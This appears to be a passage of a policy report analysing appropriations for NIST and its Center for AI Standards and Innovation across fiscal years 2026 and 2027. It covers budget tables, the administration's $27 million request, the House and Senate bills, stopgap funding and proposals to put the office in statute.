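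The negotiators did not rank the surviving tasks or assign an amount to any of them.

### The effect on NIST's laboratories

NIST's total budget rose by 60 percent, to $1,847.1 million, but the part that funds its laboratories and CAISI shrank. The STRS appropriation was $1,249.2 million, including $405.3 million for directed projects. That left $843.9 million for NIST's own programs, $13.3 million (about 1.5 percent) less than the $857.2 million in FY2025. The budget table Szakal presented in March 2026 shows where the increase went.

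| NIST budget, in millions of dollars | FY2025 | FY2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own programs in STRS | 857.2 | 843.9 | −13.3 |
| Directed projects in STRS | 0 | 405.3 | +405.3 |
| NIST's own buildings and maintenance | 87.8 | 128.0 | +40.2 |
| Directed construction projects | 0 | 257.9 | +257.9 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,156.9 | 1,847.1 | +690.2 |

Earmarks for research and construction account for $663.2 million, or 96 percent, of the increase. Part of the increase comes from comparing with FY2025, when the full-year continuing resolution removed all earmarks. But the FY2026 earmarks in STRS were also 82 percent above the FY2024 level. The negotiators seem to have kept most of what each chamber wanted, since the two committees' amounts for directed projects add up to $421.0 million, only slightly more than the final figure.

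The Senate Appropriations Committee again counted earmarks as research money in its summary of the final bill. Almost a third of the $1.25 billion that it said would spur advances in AI and other fields is earmarked for outside projects, and NIST cannot use that money for CAISI.

CAISI's ceiling is about 1.2 percent of the $843.9 million, nearly the same share as in FY2024, and the money again comes out of the laboratory budget. The Senate committee's resistance to the laboratory cuts probably helped CAISI more than the House committee's higher ceiling did. At the House committee's funding level, NIST would have had $135.5 million less to draw on for the same $10 million.

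## Spending the money and the fiscal 2027 budget, 2026

President Trump signed the FY2026 law on 23 January 2026, but NIST still had to decide in its spending plan how much of the money CAISI would get. On 27 March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, the plan was still "under Executive Branch review", according to a presentation by Szakal and Thomas Gates, the director of NIST's Budget Office.

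### The FY2026 spending plan

The appropriations act requires NIST's director to provide a plan, according to *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*, a summary by the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. If the director had 45 days, as in FY2025, and the count began with the president's signature, the plan was due by 9 March 2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee had already complained in *Senate Report 119-44* (2025) that the Commerce Department had failed to provide a substantive spending plan. A late or vague plan matters more for CAISI than for a program with its own line in the law, because the negotiators had set only a ceiling of $10 million and the plan is where NIST would commit to an actual amount. Until the committees have that amount, they cannot easily tell whether NIST later moves money away from CAISI.

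According to the March presentation, NIST planned to protect four areas from the cut to its own research programs: critical and emerging technologies, next-generation communications, cybersecurity and privacy, and measurement services. The rest of its research would absorb the loss. NIST's FY2027 budget places CAISI under critical and emerging technologies, so the office was probably safe from the cut. But that area also includes quantum science and biotechnology, and the presentation gives no amount for CAISI.

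Other 2026 documents do not establish how much CAISI received. A coalition of AI groups wrote in April that Congress had "allocated" $10 million to it, but they left out the words "up to", which make that figure a ceiling. NIST put CAISI's existing level at $11.0 million, but that figure comes from its FY2027 request and may include an adjustment for that year.

The House committee wanted a 90-day report on CAISI's resources, due on 23 April, which should have filled part of this gap. Three months later, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper by the House Science Committee's staff for a hearing, described NIST's budget but did not mention the report or give the size of CAISI's existing staff. The missing mention of the report is poor evidence that NIST missed the deadline, because the Science Committee was not among the report's intended recipients.

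### The request for $27 million

The administration had left CAISI out of its FY2026 request, but by January 2026 it openly supported a larger budget for the office. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing on 14 January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. He was answering Jay Obernolte, a California Republican working on a bill to give the office a basis in law.

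The administration requested $27 million for CAISI in its FY2027 budget, published in April. It sought this increase while proposing to cut the CJS agencies as a whole by 9.0 percent and the science agencies by 31.3 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The $27 million total equals the sum of the $10 million ceiling for FY2026, $0.947 million in adjustments and $16.053 million for expansion. But the Science Committee's staff, citing NIST's budget justification, apply the adjustments to all of the AI work in NIST's program for critical and emerging technologies, of which CAISI is only a part.

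| In millions of dollars | All AI work in the program | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| FY2026 level | 56.0 | 10.0 (the ceiling) |
| Adjustments | 0.947 | 0.947, if CAISI gets all of it |
| Expansion of CAISI | 16.053 | 16.053 |
| FY2027 request | 73.0 | 27.0 |

The first column follows the staff's account. The adjustments line in the second column is a slightly awkward inference, because agencies normally use such adjustments to cover rising costs, such as pay. If CAISI took the whole $0.947 million, the program's other AI work, which makes up more than four-fifths of the total, would get nothing for its own rising costs. If NIST divided the money in proportion to the FY2026 amounts, CAISI would get about $0.17 million, for a total of $26.2 million.

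Another explanation is that NIST was already planning to spend about $11 million on CAISI in FY2026. The expansion would bring that to $27.05 million, which rounds to the requested total. The $11 million would be about $1 million above the negotiators' ceiling for CAISI, and NIST would have to explain the excess. NIST's figure for all AI work, $56.0 million, is likewise $1 million above the negotiators' minimum of $55 million. The FY2026 spending plan should show which explanation is right.

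The FY2026 agreement left unclear whether CAISI's $10 million was part of the $55 million for AI or additional to it. In its fiscal 2027 request, NIST includes the expansion of CAISI in its AI total, which suggests that it counts the office's existing money there too. If so, CAISI would grow from about a fifth of NIST's AI budget to more than a third, while the rest of that budget would stay at about $45 million or $46 million.

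#### What the new money would buy

The staff paper divides the increase into two parts. About $11 million would help CAISI evaluate American and foreign AI systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models" and to promoting frontier AI that "protects free speech and American values". (The paper calls the first amount a "base", which makes it easy to confuse with CAISI's existing budget of about the same size. But the two parts together equal the increase, so both are probably new money.)

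The larger part closely matches the House committee's request, in its FY2026 report, for tests of both Chinese and American models. The $5 million would help NIST publish regular assessments, as the Senate committee directed, though the administration did not commit to a schedule. The administration added the work on free speech and American values, which neither committee had included in its AI instructions for FY2026. CAISI would need a different kind of test for that work than for cyberattacks or pathogens, because people disagree about which answers are correct.

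The administration tied the expansion to faster AI innovation, the adoption of American AI abroad and US dominance over foreign competitors, all goals of the president's AI Action Plan. Testing before release is not among the purposes that the staff paper quotes, though evaluations of "evolving AI systems" and the broader aim of finding national security threats could include it. The request as the staff describe it does not set money aside for such tests.

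The request would also pay for 34 new AI positions in the program. The staff paper does not assign all of them to CAISI, though the expansion of CAISI is the only AI increase it lists apart from the adjustments. The $16.053 million works out to about $472,000 per position, well above a typical federal salary, so some of the money would probably go to computing, contractors or other testing costs.

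#### The cuts to the rest of NIST

The administration asked for $853.9 million for NIST as a whole, 53.8 percent less than in FY2026. Two-thirds of the reduction would come from ending earmarks, which presidents' budgets usually leave out and Congress usually restores.

| NIST budget, in millions of dollars | FY2026 law | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own programs in STRS | 843.9 | 729.2 | −114.7 |
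| Directed projects, research and construction | 663.2 | 0 | −663.2 |
| NIST's own buildings and maintenance | 128.0 | 87.8 | −40.2 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 0 | −175.0 |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | −993.2 |

The fiscal 2027 budget would close the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which supports centers that advise manufacturers, and eliminate 89 NIST positions with it. More important for CAISI, NIST's own research programs would lose 13.6 percent of their money while CAISI's budget would more than double. Quantum science would fall by $28.0 million to $62.0 million, and biotechnology by $19.0 million to $38.0 million. CAISI's share of funding for NIST's own STRS programs would rise from about 1.2 percent to 3.7 percent.

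This makes the $27 million a smaller gain than it looks, because CAISI also relies on the laboratories' staff. For example, testing whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen requires biologists as well as computer scientists. CAISI could hire its own biologists, but then part of the increase would pay for help it now gets from other parts of NIST.

### The coalition letter

On 21 April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and 25 other signatories wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its CJS subcommittee, asking Congress to fund NIST and CAISI above FY2026 levels. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group.

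The letter is good evidence that support for CAISI extended beyond groups worried about catastrophic risks. It argued that NIST's testing and standards would help American companies compete and build public trust in AI. But it named no funding target for CAISI and did not endorse the administration's $27 million. It also used NIST's $1.85 billion total as its starting point. More than a third of that was earmarks, so Congress could raise the total and still leave less for AI testing.

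### The House and Senate bills for FY2027

The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 CJS bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill gives STRS exactly $1 billion, of which $274.6 million is for earmarks. That leaves $725.4 million for NIST's own programs, about $119 million less than in FY2026 and $4 million less than the president asked for, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The committee rejected the largest proposed cut to a NIST program, keeping the Manufacturing Extension Partnership at $175 million.

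The STRS paragraph in the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) does not mention CAISI. For STRS, the bill would again make only the table of earmarks binding. The bill would require the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to follow the reprogramming procedures whenever it departs from the amounts for specific activities in the committee's report. That is weaker than making the amounts binding, but a similar clause for STRS could have helped CAISI, and the bill has none. An amount for CAISI in the committee's report, U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) (House Report 119-652), would therefore have the same limited force as the $10 million ceiling.

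The House bill would make it hard for NIST to give CAISI the full $27 million. Doing so would leave $698.4 million for NIST's other research, about 16 percent less than the $833.9 million left for it in FY2026 if CAISI received its full $10 million.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its CJS bill with an explanatory statement on 12 November, six months after the House committee's vote. The release does not mention a vote, and the bill carries a notice that it is a draft "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Because senators have had no formal chance to change the statement, it is a weaker guide to the committee's wishes than the report of July 2025.

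In its opening pages, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other science agencies as a way to make the US more competitive. The summary from the committee's Republican majority, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and does not mention CAISI. That total is well above the president's request. The House bill provides $1.3 billion with earmarks and a little over $1.0 billion without them, but the Senate summary does not specify whether its total includes earmarks, which makes the two bills harder to compare.

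The Senate drafts may also matter to CAISI because of their reporting requirements. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026) finds that the drafts add or strengthen such requirements, including for spending plans. It links these changes to growing concern in Congress that agencies are delaying, redirecting or failing to spend their money. The foundation is an advocacy group that opposes the administration's science cuts. Better spending plans would make it easier for the committees to see what NIST had done with CAISI's budget, though they would not increase it.

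### Stopgap funding since October 2026

Neither bill became law before FY2027 began on 1 October. The Senate had prepared for this in early August by passing a continuing resolution 90 to 6, according to CBS News' *Senate approves bill to fund government into December* (2026). Roll Call's *Funding patch passes Senate to head off fall shutdown* (2026) reported that the House was away until September. Congress then finished passing the measure, which keeps the government open through 11 December.

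Another extension is likely. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said in November that he heard no one talking about finishing the regular bills, only about a stopgap until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House has reportedly suggested that the stopgap run until 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February. If Congress passes nothing by the deadline, agencies will face their third funding lapse of 2026.

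Under a stopgap, the FY2026 level remains the starting point for CAISI's funding. The current measure covers 72 days, about a fifth of the fiscal year, so the $10 million ceiling would be prorated to about $2 million, compared with $5.3 million for the requested $27 million. If Congress extended the stopgap to 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year, the prorated ceiling would rise to about $5 million, less than a fifth of the full request.

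These are estimates of CAISI's share, not legal limits, because OMB releases money for the STRS account and NIST divides it. NIST could move some laboratory money to CAISI, subject to the rules on reprogramming, or use unspent FY2026 money. But hiring all 34 people before Congress agreed to pay for them would be risky, because NIST would have to keep paying their salaries if the final law left CAISI at $10 million.

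### Bills to put CAISI in law

A secretary's announcement gave CAISI its name and tasks, and a later secretary could change both again. Several members of Congress want to establish the office by statute. According to MeriTalk, Obernolte announced plans to do so in what he called the Great American AI Act, following a recommendation of the House's bipartisan AI task force. A broader AI bill from Rep. Lieu opens with a section on CAISI under its present name. In the Senate, S. 3952 would also establish the office by statute.

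In June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its acronym. The center would evaluate AI risks to national and economic security and work with companies on tests and voluntary standards, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Collaboration would remain voluntary, as in Lutnick's plan.

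The bill would authorize $20 million a year for FY2027 through FY2032, or $120 million in all. The annual amount is twice the FY2026 ceiling but $7 million less than the administration requested for FY2027. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said he supported a higher level. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he called it important that the center be "adequately funded".

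An authorization would not supply any of that money, and appropriators could still give the center $10 million or less. CAISI would mainly gain permanence. A secretary could no longer abolish it, because Congress would have established it by law, and NIST would have a legal duty to maintain it even in years when the appropriations committees gave it little attention.
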